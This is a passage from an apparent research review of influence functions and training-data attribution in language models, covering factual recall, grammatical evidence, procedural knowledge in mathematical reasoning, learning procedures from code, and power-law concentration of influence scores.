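Even for the largest model, only a minority of the top passages entail the fact being queried. Chang and colleagues sorted that model's top ten C4 passages for each query by how they related to the fact. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top passages entailed the fact, and roughly another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name.

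Some of these passages support a general pattern. For the query that completes "Disneyland is named after" with "Walt Disney", the top passage states that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It doesn't mention Disneyland, but it shows the same relation between a place and a person whose surname appears in the place name. Other passages make a particular answer more likely whatever the question. For instance, documents that mention English would make "English" a more likely answer to any question about a language. Across the queries, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer.

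Names can also support a guess. One query is about where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the answer is Addis Ababa. The top passage is a profile of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia, and the next is a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with Addis Ababa in its title. Neither mentions Shumye, but both link his first name to Ethiopia or its capital. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model relies on such associations when it hasn't learned about the person, and they found more partial matches for rarer facts. In another case, a passage gives a man's birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess at his native language.

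The passage about the professor and the court case about elevator clips, which Grosse and colleagues found for their smallest model, each share a word with their query but are about something else. In the court case, "clips" has a different meaning and doesn't help with the arithmetic, whereas a first name is real evidence about where someone lived. A count of shared words would treat both documents alike, so a fall in lexical overlap might not show whether the lost matches were accidental or useful.

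Some top passages seem to be errors. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the first result advertises a podcast about comics and films. Long or repetitive passages also sometimes score highly, perhaps because many faintly relevant statements add up. Very common facts had fewer entailing passages than moderately common ones. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous prompts in the dataset and partly to the model having learned these facts so early that their gradients were small by the end of training.

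They also ran TrackStar on the 8-billion-parameter model with prompts outside factual recall. The model solved only 1.6% of a set of arithmetic word problems, yet the top passages for the correct answers generally contained mathematical operations and similar problems. A model's most influential documents can therefore be on the right subject even when it almost always fails the task. In the comparison by Grosse and colleagues, the smallest model was also tested on answers it could seldom have written, and its top documents were often irrelevant. Poor ability alone may not explain that result, though the two studies scored documents differently and the passages in the TrackStar test had to support only a short answer.

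### Changing the training data for small and large models

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that small models are usually a good guide to how a large model will respond to new data, even if the documents that matter change with model size. They trained language models of several sizes, from about 40 million to 760 million parameters, on each of ten datasets. Six of these came from single sources such as Wikipedia, books or scientific articles, and algorithms selected the other four. They then measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that helped the small models also helped the 760-million-parameter model.

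The small models' losses were highly correlated with the large model's on four of the test sets, which were C4 and the Pile (both general text collections) and LAMBADA and HellaSwag (both tests of text completion). The main comparison used a small model trained with 175 times less compute than the large one. (The main text lists this model at 57 million parameters, but the appendix lists 82 million and 85 times less compute.) On HellaSwag, the correlation was high even for small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing. The correlation was lower on SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) and TriviaQA (trivia questions), especially for the smallest model, which was trained with 370 times less compute.

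These correlations describe the effect of replacing an entire training set, so the documents that rank first for one query could still change with model size. Suppose that, for both a small and a large model, training on an encyclopaedia lowers the loss on some query by 4 nats, training on forum posts by 2 and training on source code by 1. Three quarters of each reduction might come from documents that repeat the query's words in the small model, and from documents on the same theme in the large one. The two models' losses would then correlate perfectly across the three datasets, even if the small model's top ten documents were all word matches and the large model's were all thematic. This requires only that sources with many word matches also have many thematic ones, as an encyclopaedia plausibly does.

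Khaddaj and colleagues come closer to the question in experiments with image classifiers. They scored training images with TRAK, which, like TrackStar, compares compressed gradients. The most helpful and most harmful images for a given test image overlapped heavily across model sizes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, scores from models 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour nearly as well as its own scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.19 instead of 0.21. Both correlations are low, so two rankings could differ a good deal and still predict about equally well. They also found the overlap in images, which have no obvious equivalent of two texts using the same word with different meanings.

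For language models, each document has one score for a whole test set. Among the documents that most helped on SQuAD, the examples include an interview with questions from an audience for the 125-million-parameter model, quiz answers for the 350-million-parameter model and a city's answers to residents' questions for the largest model. Like the test, these documents consist of questions and answers, but they cover different subjects. Averaging over about 23,000 questions would favour documents that match the test's format, because all the questions share that format, while a document on a single topic helps with few of them. Many of the other examples have no visible connection to the test at any model size.

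The largest model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained is also slightly smaller than the smallest one that Grosse and colleagues examined, so its behaviour is weak evidence about a change that appears between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Within their range of sizes and on most of their test sets, Khaddaj and colleagues' results do rule out one version of the scale claim, that small and large models benefit from entirely different kinds of data.

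### Grammatical constructions and related sentences

A third kind of query tests grammar, where researchers can say in advance what a relevant document should contain. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the sentences behind 15 grammatical abilities. Direct evidence for an ability is a sentence that contains the relevant construction, while indirect evidence is a sentence that lacks the construction but still helps the model learn it.

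One of the constructions is agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its subject when another noun comes between them. In "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", the pronoun has to agree with "adults", not "Victoria". One of the most influential pieces of indirect evidence is the sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It also has a reflexive pronoun that agrees with its subject, but lacks the relative clause ("who left Victoria") that makes the first sentence difficult.

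The researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting weights. The queries were pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical (x⁺) and one not (x⁻), and the score tracked the model's preference between them:

m = log p(x⁺) − log p(x⁻), with the loss ℓ = −log σ(m)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns m into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is high when the model scores the wrong sentence higher, and pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin contribute little. Dai and colleagues averaged the loss over 307 to 462 pairs per construction and ranked all the training sentences with EK-FAC. They then removed direct evidence with handwritten rules and kept the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

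To check whether these sentences mattered, they deleted them and trained a new model from the same starting weights, with the rest of the data in the same order. They compared it with a model trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. For all 15 constructions and all five models, deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy on new sentence pairs more than deleting the random ones did. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Including all controls, the check involved training 275 models and took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Few influence studies have tested their rankings with so much retraining, which was feasible here only because the models are tiny.

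Shared vocabulary explains little of the effect. Deleting the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest for vocabulary shared with the queries reduced accuracy less than deleting the influential sentences. By BM25, the indirect evidence was only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar to the queries as random sentences were. Its structure was much more distinctive. For the 11 constructions that could be compared, it met the handwritten rules' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

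The balance between direct and indirect evidence depends heavily on how many of the top-ranked sentences are counted. Direct evidence made up no more than 34.1% of the top 60,000 sentences for any construction, and the median was 5.7%. But most of the constructions don't have 60,000 direct examples in the whole corpus, and some have a few hundred at most, so direct examples could not have filled the list. Among the top 100 sentences, direct evidence was the majority for four constructions.

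| Construction | Direct evidence in top 100 | In top 60,000 | In whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is" and "there are" with quantifiers | 90.0% | 14.9% | 1.17% |
| Verb agreement across a phrase that modifies the subject | 71.0% | 34.1% | 18.30% |
| Words such as "ever" after a negation | 67.8% | 5.7% | 0.52% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 66.2% | 15.1% | 2.82% |
| Reflexive agreement across a relative clause | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

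Scarcity doesn't fully explain the results, since direct examples of comparisons with quantifiers ("more than", "at most") are 7.23% of the corpus and only 9.2% of the top 100. Some of the evidence classed as indirect is also fairly direct. For agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, the rules count a sentence as direct only if the noun is on a fixed list, so a sentence containing "those products" counts as indirect because "products" isn't on the list.

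Dai and colleagues also found that, in the five constructions with enough direct examples for the comparison, deleting indirect evidence did more harm than deleting 60,000 direct examples. This doesn't establish that indirect evidence is more valuable in general, because they chose the indirect sentences for their high influence and the direct ones at random, and some direct examples remained in the corpus in every case.

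The influential sentences for these models share structure more than vocabulary with the queries, even though the models have less than a tenth of the parameters of the smallest one in the study by Grosse and colleagues. This seems to conflict with the claim that small models match words and large models match something deeper, but the form of the queries probably explains much of the result. All the words before the two sentences of a pair diverge have the same probability in both, so they cancel out of m. A training sentence that only helps the model predict "Victoria" therefore gains no influence. Averaging over hundreds of pairs with different nouns and verbs further weakens the effect of individual words. In an ordinary query, every token of the completion counts towards the score, so shared words can matter more.

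The query and the model's size both affect how abstract its influential documents appear, and even a very small model can draw on structure. Dai and colleagues tested only one size and are cautious about larger models. They cite the correlations reported by Khaddaj and colleagues as a reason to think Dai's method would still work on larger models, and the findings of Grosse and colleagues as a reason to expect a different mix of influential sentences.

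### A possible reconciliation

As models grow, their most influential documents may become more relevant in every task, but more abstract only where relevance requires it. This explanation fits most of these results, though none of the studies tested it. Accidental word matches would lose influence in every task, and the documents that replace them would depend on what the completion requires. For recall, a document that states the fact is the most useful, so documents that entail the fact would gain influence. Few documents contain the answer for a joke, a refusal or a worked solution, so documents with the same theme or procedure would gain influence instead. For a grammatical choice, the useful documents would be those that share a construction.

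A possible cause is that a weak model predicts many rare words badly in any context, so almost any document containing "Nickelback" improves its predictions for a query that mentions the band. A better model already predicts the word well in ordinary uses, so only documents that show how the word relates to the rest of the query help much. If so, training a model for longer should have a similar effect to adding parameters. Chang and colleagues report that entailment rises with training tokens, which is consistent with this.

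*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) counts short strings of words instead of relying mainly on gradients. It measures how closely a model's performance follows the frequencies of these strings in its pretraining data, and treats a close match as a sign of memorisation. The match was strongest for TriviaQA, weaker for exam questions and insignificant for translation. As models grew, better memorisation accounted for much of the improvement on TriviaQA, while generalisation mattered more for exam questions, translation and grade-school mathematics. This difference between trivia and the other tasks also roughly fits the reading, although a match with string frequencies doesn't show that the influential documents state the answer.

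The 52-billion-parameter model's top document for the Washington query, the one about *Doctor Who*, fits badly with this theory because it looks like an accidental match that persists despite the model's size. It could be an error of the scoring method, as the Cadillac result may be, but the theory is hard to refute if every document that doesn't fit can be dismissed as noise. The two main trends also come from different methods. TrackStar gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common and removes the effect of gradient length, and both choices affect which documents rank first. Part of the contrast between factual recall and open-ended answers could therefore come from the differences between TrackStar and EK-FAC.

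A proper test would apply one scoring method to one family of models, trained on the same data, with queries from several tasks. For each query's top 100 documents, researchers would record whether the document entails the answer, how many words it shares with the query, and whether readers who don't know the model's size judge it to have the same theme or procedure as the query. They would need to separate shared words that carry information about the answer, like the name Alemayehu, from those that match by accident, like "clips". Testing checkpoints from different stages of training would help separate the effect of size from that of better prediction. Researchers would also need to group factual queries by how often the fact appears in the corpus, since this changes the share of documents that entail the answer.

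Chang and colleagues have published the top passages for arithmetic and story prompts, but only for their 8-billion-parameter model. Repeating these searches on the 154-million and 1-billion models would be a natural start. If the reading is right, accidental matches should become rarer on every task as models grow, while entailing documents should become more common for facts, and documents with a shared theme or procedure should become more common for stories and word problems. The reading would be wrong if accidental matches declined only on the open-ended prompts, or if thematic documents also displaced entailing ones on factual queries.

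## Procedural knowledge as the source of mathematical reasoning

Procedural knowledge is information on how to reach an answer. For the calculation (7 − 4) × 7, a training document can provide it by working through a similar problem, such as (9 − 2) × 5, or by explaining that the part in brackets comes first. A document can also help the model without providing procedural knowledge. It might state the answer, 21, or a single step, such as 7 − 4 = 3 or 3 × 7 = 21. It might also contain no arithmetic and share only a layout with the solution, for example by starting one line with "First" and the next with "Now".

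Ruis and colleagues tested two accounts of how models solve simple mathematical problems. In the first, retrieval, a model has memorised the results of individual steps and combines them, so a few documents containing those steps should strongly influence the queries that need them and have little influence on others. In the second, the model generalises from procedures in its training data, so the most influential documents should show the method, whatever numbers they use, and each should contribute a little to many queries of the same kind. These accounts are two ends of a range, and a model could do some of both. In their web post, they say they began the project suspecting that models relied on retrieval.

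### The problems and the documents

The two models have 7 and 35 billion parameters, belong to Cohere's Command R series and were trained on the same data. The sample of 5 million documents contains six from every training batch, so it resembles the full corpus in content and in when each document appeared in training. Each model had 40 reasoning, 40 factual and 20 control queries, and a fine-tuned version of the model generated the completions.

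The researchers looked for tasks on which a model solved at least 80% of 100 test problems. For the 7B model, they used 20 queries on two-step arithmetic and 20 on the slope of a line through two points. For the 35B model, they used the same slope queries and 20 on solving linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. They had to restrict the numbers to reach 80%. The arithmetic problems use numbers from 0 to 20 and have positive answers, while the other problems use numbers from 0 to 100. No answer in any of the tasks is a fraction.

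One query is to find the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), which is the change in y divided by the change in x, or 19 / (−19) = −1. The 7B model's completion computes both differences and their ratio, then needlessly multiplies the ratio by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", but still ends with −1. The influence score covers the whole completion, including the unnecessary step.

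The factual queries show what retrieval looks like in the scores, because a model can't work out the height of Mount Everest from other facts. Each model answered half of its factual queries correctly. Only 16 of the 40 queries are the same for both models, and the 35B model's questions are more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened.

### Correlations between queries on the same task

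For every pair of queries, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between all 5 million documents' influence scores for one query and their scores for the other. A high correlation means that documents that help with one query tend to help with the other, and documents that harm one tend to harm the other. The average correlation was 0.32 for pairs of slope queries on the 7B model. For pairs of factual queries, it was 0.06 on the 7B model and 0.03 on the 35B model. Pairs of reasoning queries from different tasks mostly showed no correlation.

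With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.002 would be statistically significant, so the sizes of these correlations matter more than their p-values. To judge what size is meaningful, the researchers used control queries, which resemble the main queries but need neither reasoning nor recall because the prompt contains the answer. In one, the model is told that the slope of a line is −22 and then asked for the slope, with the usual instruction to think step by step at the end. This query's scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the 7B model's slope queries, so the topic and the word "slope" explain little of the 0.32 correlation.

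Some control queries did correlate with each other, however. One states that there are 21 kids in a bus and asks how many there are, and another does the same with 132 marbles in a jar. Their correlation was 0.38, higher than the average between slope queries, though neither needs a calculation. Ruis and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. For each kind of query, they set a threshold at roughly the highest correlation between a query of that kind and one of any other kind, then counted how many pairs of the same kind exceeded it.

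| Queries | Pairs above the threshold | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Two-step arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Factual, 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Factual, 35B | 0 of 780 | – |

The linear equations do badly on this test, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities can explain most of the correlations for these questions. They connect this to the model's weaker ability on the task, since it could solve the equations only when the unknown was called x and had a positive value. The evidence for shared procedures therefore comes from the slope questions on both models and the arithmetic questions on the smaller one.

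### Layout and procedure

The highest correlations occur when two completions share both a procedure and a layout. In one pair of slope queries with a correlation of 0.89, the completions are identical except for their numbers. In another pair, the completions use the same formula and reach the same answer, −22, but one has fewer line breaks, and the correlation is 0.55. For arithmetic, the correlation between (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15, which the model solved in the same words, is 0.94. Both (5 + 6) × 10 and (6 + 10) × 6 require an addition followed by a multiplication, but their completions word the second step differently, and the correlation is 0.49.

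Layout and procedure partly overlap here. Writing out "change in y" over "change in x" and then filling in the numbers is a procedure, and a document that makes this text more probable helps the model follow it. But line breaks contribute nothing to the mathematics, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.55 is a reason to discount the size of the correlations, though not their existence.

A high correlation also means the particular numbers hardly affect which documents are influential. This seems to conflict with the retrieval account, since a document that states 3 × 7 = 21 should help mainly with queries that need that product. But most of the tokens in these completions would be the same for any numbers. The score adds up the effects on all the tokens, so documents that help the model set out a solution could score highly wherever the model gets the 3 and the 21. Ruis and colleagues suggest that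 the attention layers, which their scores leave out, may determine the numbers.

Slope problems and many of the arithmetic problems involve subtraction, so a document that taught the model to subtract should help with both. But the scores for the two tasks hardly correlate, which also suggests that the scores mostly reflect the form of a whole solution rather than its elementary operations.

One could separate these possibilities by computing influence for only the tokens that state a result. Another test would use the same layout for two different procedures, such as finding the slope and the midpoint of the same two points, and compare their correlation with the correlation for one procedure in two layouts. The existing control queries don't do this because their completions are usually much shorter than a worked solution. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token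 at a Time* (2025) takes a complementary approach, estimating for each token in a model's reasoning how far frequent continuations in the pretraining data account for it.

### Searching for the answers

Ruis and colleagues also looked for each query's answer in its 500 highest-ranked documents, the top 0.01% of the sample. They first divided each influence score by the length of the document's gradient, which reduces noise. They searched the top 100 documents for keywords and checked the matches by hand. For the full 500, they asked Command R+, a larger model with about 100 billion parameters, whether each document contained the answer, and then checked the documents it flagged. For reasoning queries, they also counted an answer as present if its steps were spread over several documents.

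The 7B model's top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of factual queries (11 of 20) and 7.4% of reasoning queries (two queries). For the 35B model, the figures were 30% (6 of 20) and zero. Ruis and colleagues explain in the web post that these percentages include only the queries each model answered correctly. The two factual percentages can't be used to compare model sizes because most of the factual questions differ between the models.

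Documents containing the answers to factual questions often ranked near the top. For the question about the tallest mountain, documents with the answer ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 on the 7B model. The first was a list of trivia questions that included almost the same question. Some answers appeared in documents in other languages, such as a Portuguese news report about a climber on Everest.

One of the two reasoning answers is less of an exception than it seems. For the query (5 − 3) × 12, the second-ranked document is a worksheet on the order of operations that includes 5 − 3 = 2 inside a longer expression. This worksheet is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, so it probably ranks highly because it demonstrates the method. By contrast, a pest-control page that answers a question about housefly larvae is not in the top ten for any other query.

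Answers missing from the sample can't be influential, so the researchers also searched part of the remaining documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained the result of a step. They found every step for only one query, in two documents ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351 out of 5 million. For slopes and linear equations, they found the results of just three steps outside the top 500. They tested the 35B model only on these two tasks, so its score of zero may largely reflect how rare the relevant sums are. The evidence that answers have little influence even when they are in the sample comes mainly from arithmetic on the 7B model.

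The counts of individual documents also give a less stark contrast than the percentages:

| Model and queries | Documents found with an answer or step | Of these, in the top 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, factual | 73 | 35 |
| 7B, reasoning steps | 43 | 9 |
| 35B, factual | 17 | 15 |
| 35B, reasoning steps | 7 | 4 |

A document chosen at random has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in the top 0.02%, so documents that contain a step rank far higher than chance. The search was more thorough at the top of the rankings, which inflates these shares, and a page full of small sums would also be useful as a demonstration of arithmetic. Even a number puzzle containing 4 + 5 = 9, which Ruis and colleagues give as an example of a low-ranked answer, ranks 2,140th, in the top 0.05%. The results are evidence against the model depending on a few documents for each step, but it may still gain a little from seeing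 the step itself.

The search could miss retrieval for another reason. If a model has read 3 × 7 = 21 many thousands of times, one more copy will hardly change its predictions, so no single copy would rank highly even if the model recalls the product from memory. This may partly explain why Chang and colleagues found relatively few entailing passages for very common facts. But the height of Mount Everest must also be common in web text, and documents stating it still ranked at the top. The objection is stronger if multiplication facts are much more common than Everest's height, which seems likely for the smallest numbers.

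### Documents that show how to calculate a slope

The slope queries provide the most direct evidence that mathematical reasoning draws on procedural knowledge. Ruis and colleagues read the top 100 documents for each query. They found documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, for 16 of the 20 queries on the 7B model and all 20 on the 35B model. One is a JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line. Another is a multiple-choice question whose correct option is the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Neither contains the numbers in the query or a worked example.

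These findings come from only 20 distinct documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations. On the 7B model, 18 of them appear in at least one query's top 100, 38 times in total. On the 35B model, only 8 appear, but 51 times in total, so the larger model's queries share fewer documents more consistently. Across the 20 rankings of 100 places each, the slope documents fill about 2% of the places on the 7B model and 2.6% on the 35B model.

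The researchers had Command R+ label the top 500 documents for every reasoning query. For the 7B model's slope queries, the label for similar arithmetic on similar numbers appeared 7,312 times across 10,000 query-document pairs. The label for code that finds the slope between two points appeared 1,633 times, and the label for mathematics that does so appeared 2,490 times. For linear equations, the most common label was for mathematics that contains such equations without solving them. This fits the weak correlations for that task, since an unsolved equation doesn't show how to solve it.

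The labels are only a rough guide. Command R+ could give a document several labels, and it applied the step-by-step reasoning label, which would have been the most relevant to procedural knowledge, so freely that the researchers discarded it. The hand-checked slope documents are therefore stronger evidence than the label counts, though they cover only one of the three tasks.

### Code among helpful and harmful documents

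Ruis and colleagues compared the sources of influential documents with the mix of sources in the pretraining data. Among the top 50 documents for reasoning queries, StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, was 50 times as common as in the pretraining data for the 7B model and 62 times as common for the 35B model. A source of mathematics and trivia was 24 times as common for the 7B model and 21 times for the 35B model. Among the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents, other code was about twice as common as in the pretraining data for reasoning queries, but half as common for factual queries. The influential documents for factual queries came more from trivia and Wikipedia.

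The same sources are over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the completions. Code therefore strongly affects these solutions in both directions, so the result doesn't imply that adding more code would help. The researchers leave open which kinds of code help and which do harm.

Code and StackExchange were also over-represented for the control queries, which need no calculation. This also weakens the claim that code matters for reasoning in particular. Scientific papers from arXiv were less over-represented for the controls than for the real problems, so their influence may be more specific to reasoning. Part of the effect of code could come from its form, since numbered steps, equals signs and short declarative lines are common in both code and the models' completions.

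*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also says it is unclear why code helps. It names syntactic regularity, abstract structure and style as possible reasons, and tries to separate their effects by training models on altered code. Some alterations remove whitespace or shuffle comments, and others rewrite the program as pseudocode or a flowchart.

### Easy problems and two model sizes

Subtraction and multiplication of small numbers are among the easiest cases for generalisation, because one short method covers every problem and examples of it are common. Ruis and colleagues claim only that models can, in principle, reason by combining information from documents with related procedures. Their claim is compatible with models sometimes retrieving answers, especially if a benchmark's solutions appear often in the training data. We can also infer little from these results about proofs or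 long competition problems, where much of the work is choosing a method.

The researchers also found no evidence that models generalise from one kind of problem to another, so their ability is narrower than the phrase "learning to reason" suggests. A document about slopes helped with slope problems but did not noticeably help with linear equations.

The study covers only two models, so it can't establish a trend with size. Only the slope task and 16 factual questions were given to both. On those 36 prompts, the scores of the 5 million documents had an average correlation of 0.02 between the two models. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered in the same words. Ruis and colleagues relate this to the finding that larger models draw on more abstract documents, but a low correlation shows only that the rankings differ, not that one model draws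 on more abstract documents.

Errors in the scores might also lower the correlation between models. On a model with 124 million parameters, the study's extra approximations gave scores that correlated at 0.93 with those from a fuller calculation, so the approximations would have to be far less accurate on the large models to explain a value near zero. Six of the slope documents, which are among the most relevant here, rank in the top 100 for both models, but this overlap is compatible with almost no correlation across millions of other documents.

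### Influential examples for mathematics and code

Later work has applied influence functions to harder problems, though with fine-tuning data instead of pretraining documents. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of mathematics and programming examples. They used EK-FAC to score each example by its effect on the average log-probability of 100 correct solutions. Examples from the same subject as the solutions ranked highest, but examples from each subject also helped with the other. Among the mathematics examples, those with symbols such as x helped most with programming.

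This is some evidence of the transfer between tasks that Ruis and colleagues did not find, but the two studies address different questions. Averaging over 100 solutions favours whatever many problems have in common, and a fine-tuning example can help by showing the model how to answer, even if it doesn't teach a new procedure.

Kou and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Hard mathematics and programming problems had the most influence on mathematics, while easy programming problems had the most on programming. To test this, they trained again on altered versions of the data. One version replaced easy mathematics with hard problems and hard programming with easy problems, and another did the reverse. They compared accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students,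 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.0% | 6.7% | 33.8% |
| 7B, hard mathematics and easy code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 35.3% |
| 7B, easy mathematics and hard code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 14B, original | 20.0% | 13.3% | 45.3% |
| 14B, hard mathematics and easy code | 23.0% | 23.3% | 45.5% |
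| 14B, easy mathematics and hard code | 20.0% | 23.3% | 43.8% |

The recommended mixture did at least as well as the others in every column, but the AIME gains are less convincing because a year's AIME has 30 problems, so a rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers. The opposite mixture also matched or beat the original data on AIME, which suggests that some of the gain came from something other than difficulty. The programming results follow the predicted order for both sizes, with the clearest drop when hard code replaced easy code.

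The researchers also scored the individual tokens of these examples. In mathematics, the most influential tokens were often connecting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", while in programming they were headings, code markers and function definitions. So here too, much of the influence comes from text that organises a solution. Some of this organisation seems to affect accuracy. When Kou and colleagues cut the passages where a solution tries another approach after reaching the right answer, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.2% to 73.8%.

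### Whether models can learn a procedure from code alone

The JavaScript function for lines raises the question of whether reading a program teaches a model to carry it out. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, 2025) tested this with short Python functions that turn one whole number into another through loops, conditions and arithmetic. The researchers generated the functions and gave them invented names. The training data contained the code for 200 functions, but worked examples for only 100 of them. The model then had to work out the results of the other 100 for given inputs, without seeing the code again.

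Models gained little or no ability to execute the test functions when trained only on those functions' code, or only on the code and examples of other functions. Combining the two stages was much more effective. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was first trained on the other functions, where it learned how code relates to its results, and then on the test functions' code. After both stages, it got 37% of the answers right. Before training it got none, because it had never encountered the functions.

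This helps explain how a bare formula could be influential in pretraining. Influence scores describe a finished model, which has already trained on many programs and calculations. It resembles Qwen3 after the first stage, when new code is useful to it. At the start of training, it might have learned nothing from the same function. Cook and colleagues found that the reverse order also worked, since a model could train on all the code first and become able to use it later through practice on other functions.

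They also compared learning a procedure with learning from cases. They trained GPT-4o on the code for invented ciphers, which shift letters along the alphabet, or on examples in which some shifts were much more common than others. Training on the examples made the model less accurate on the rare shifts than on the common ones, while training on the code made its accuracy more even. Combining the two worked best. In the experiment with invented functions, the code in the second stage helped about as much as up to 100 worked examples, though this comparison doesn't count the training in the first stage.

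At 37% accuracy, the models were far from dependable, and they did better with the code in the prompt. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) also reports that adding procedural knowledge to prompts helped more than adding facts. Each function appeared in training five times, and the requests that introduced the code had to vary. Models learned better from code than from descriptions in ordinary language, but the gap was smaller for larger models. Because these experiments fine-tuned models that already knew Python, they show that a procedure can pass from text into a model's parameters, but not how often this happens in pretraining.

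A model that has learned a procedure from code may be able to use it in another form. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python could also apply them in programming languages left out of the fine-tuning. A shared layout could not fully explain this transfer, because the languages express the same algorithm in different syntax.

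### Training on the output of simple algorithms

A different line of work trains models on data that contains no facts or familiar wording. This data is also called "procedural", but here the word means that a simple algorithm generates it, as with long strings of nested brackets. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of generated data improved different skills. Training on nested brackets helped models with a task that requires recalling an earlier item, probably because matching a bracket means keeping track of the one that opened it. For multiplication, well-chosen generated data prepared models better than ordinary web text did, though some combinations of data and task brought no benefit.

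In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained on such data before standard pretraining then learned faster and did better on language, code and informal mathematics. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) found that brief training on an abstract memory task later helped small models answer questions that require several linked facts. Bracket strings contain neither the answers to these questions nor instructions for solving them, so the benefit must come from something more general than a procedure for one task. An influence score would probably miss much of this benefit, because adding one more bracket string to a finished model is very different from starting its training with them.

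## How widely influence is spread over documents

If a model solves slope problems by generalising from demonstrations, each solution should draw on many documents. Influence can be widespread in three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. First, each document may have little influence per nat of the completion's information content. Second, the highest-ranked documents may hold only a small share of the total positive influence (low concentration). Third, the same documents may influence the answers to many queries.

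Imagine a corpus of 1,000 documents and two queries whose completions have the same information content. The following patterns of scores are all possible:

| Scores | Effect of each influential document | Share of the top ten, per query | Documents that serve both queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 documents score 0.001 on both queries | small | 1% | 1,000 |
| Ten documents score 0.001 on both queries, the rest zero | small | 100% | 10 |
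| 500 documents score 0.001 on one query only, the other 500 on the other only | small | 2% | 0 |
| All 1,000 documents score 0.5 on both queries | large | 1% | 1,000 |

The size of individual documents' effects doesn't determine how concentrated influence is. Ten documents can account for most of the influence on a model's output even if each has only a small effect. The correlations between slope queries are evidence that many documents influence several queries, but they don't measure how much each document contributes or what share of the total comes from the most influential ones.

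### Power-law tails

Grosse and colleagues scored over 5 million unfiltered documents for influence and fitted curves to the 500 highest scores for each of eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model. For most of the queries, a power law fitted better than six alternatives, including the exponential and Weibull distributions. Under a power law, doubling the score divides the number of documents above it by the same factor, however high the score is. Extreme values are therefore rare, but much more common than under a bell curve. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts human heights, where the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest, with the populations of American towns and cities, which differ by a factor of at least 150,000.

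Grosse and colleagues checked the fits with a test that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). The test generates artificial datasets from the fitted power law and counts how often they match the curve less well than the real scores do. If this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, the test rejects the power law. It rejected the power law for two of the eight queries, including the one about the composition of water, and a third was at the threshold. Passing the test shows only that the scores are consistent with a power law.

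On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The paper describes this distribution as sparse, but 1% of 5 million documents is still 50,000, which is consistent with its conclusion that influence does not come from a handful of documents.

Grosse and colleagues call these percentages a crude measure because they leave out negative scores. Suppose the top documents raise the log-probability by 10 nats in total, while the rest raise it by 50 nats and lower it by 50, more or less at random. The top documents then account for only 10 of the 60 positive nats, or 17%, even though they produce the whole net effect. The researchers suspect that their percentages understate concentration for this reason, and they know of no good way to correct them.

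### Two conventions for the exponent

An exponent, α, describes how quickly the tail of a power law falls, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Grosse and colleagues report an α of 2.1 for one of their queries about paperclips, 2.28 for the query about shutting down the assistant and 2.57 for the water query. They print this formula for the share of tail documents that score below x, where x_min is the score at which the tail begins:

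CDF(x) = 1 − (x / x_min)^(−α)

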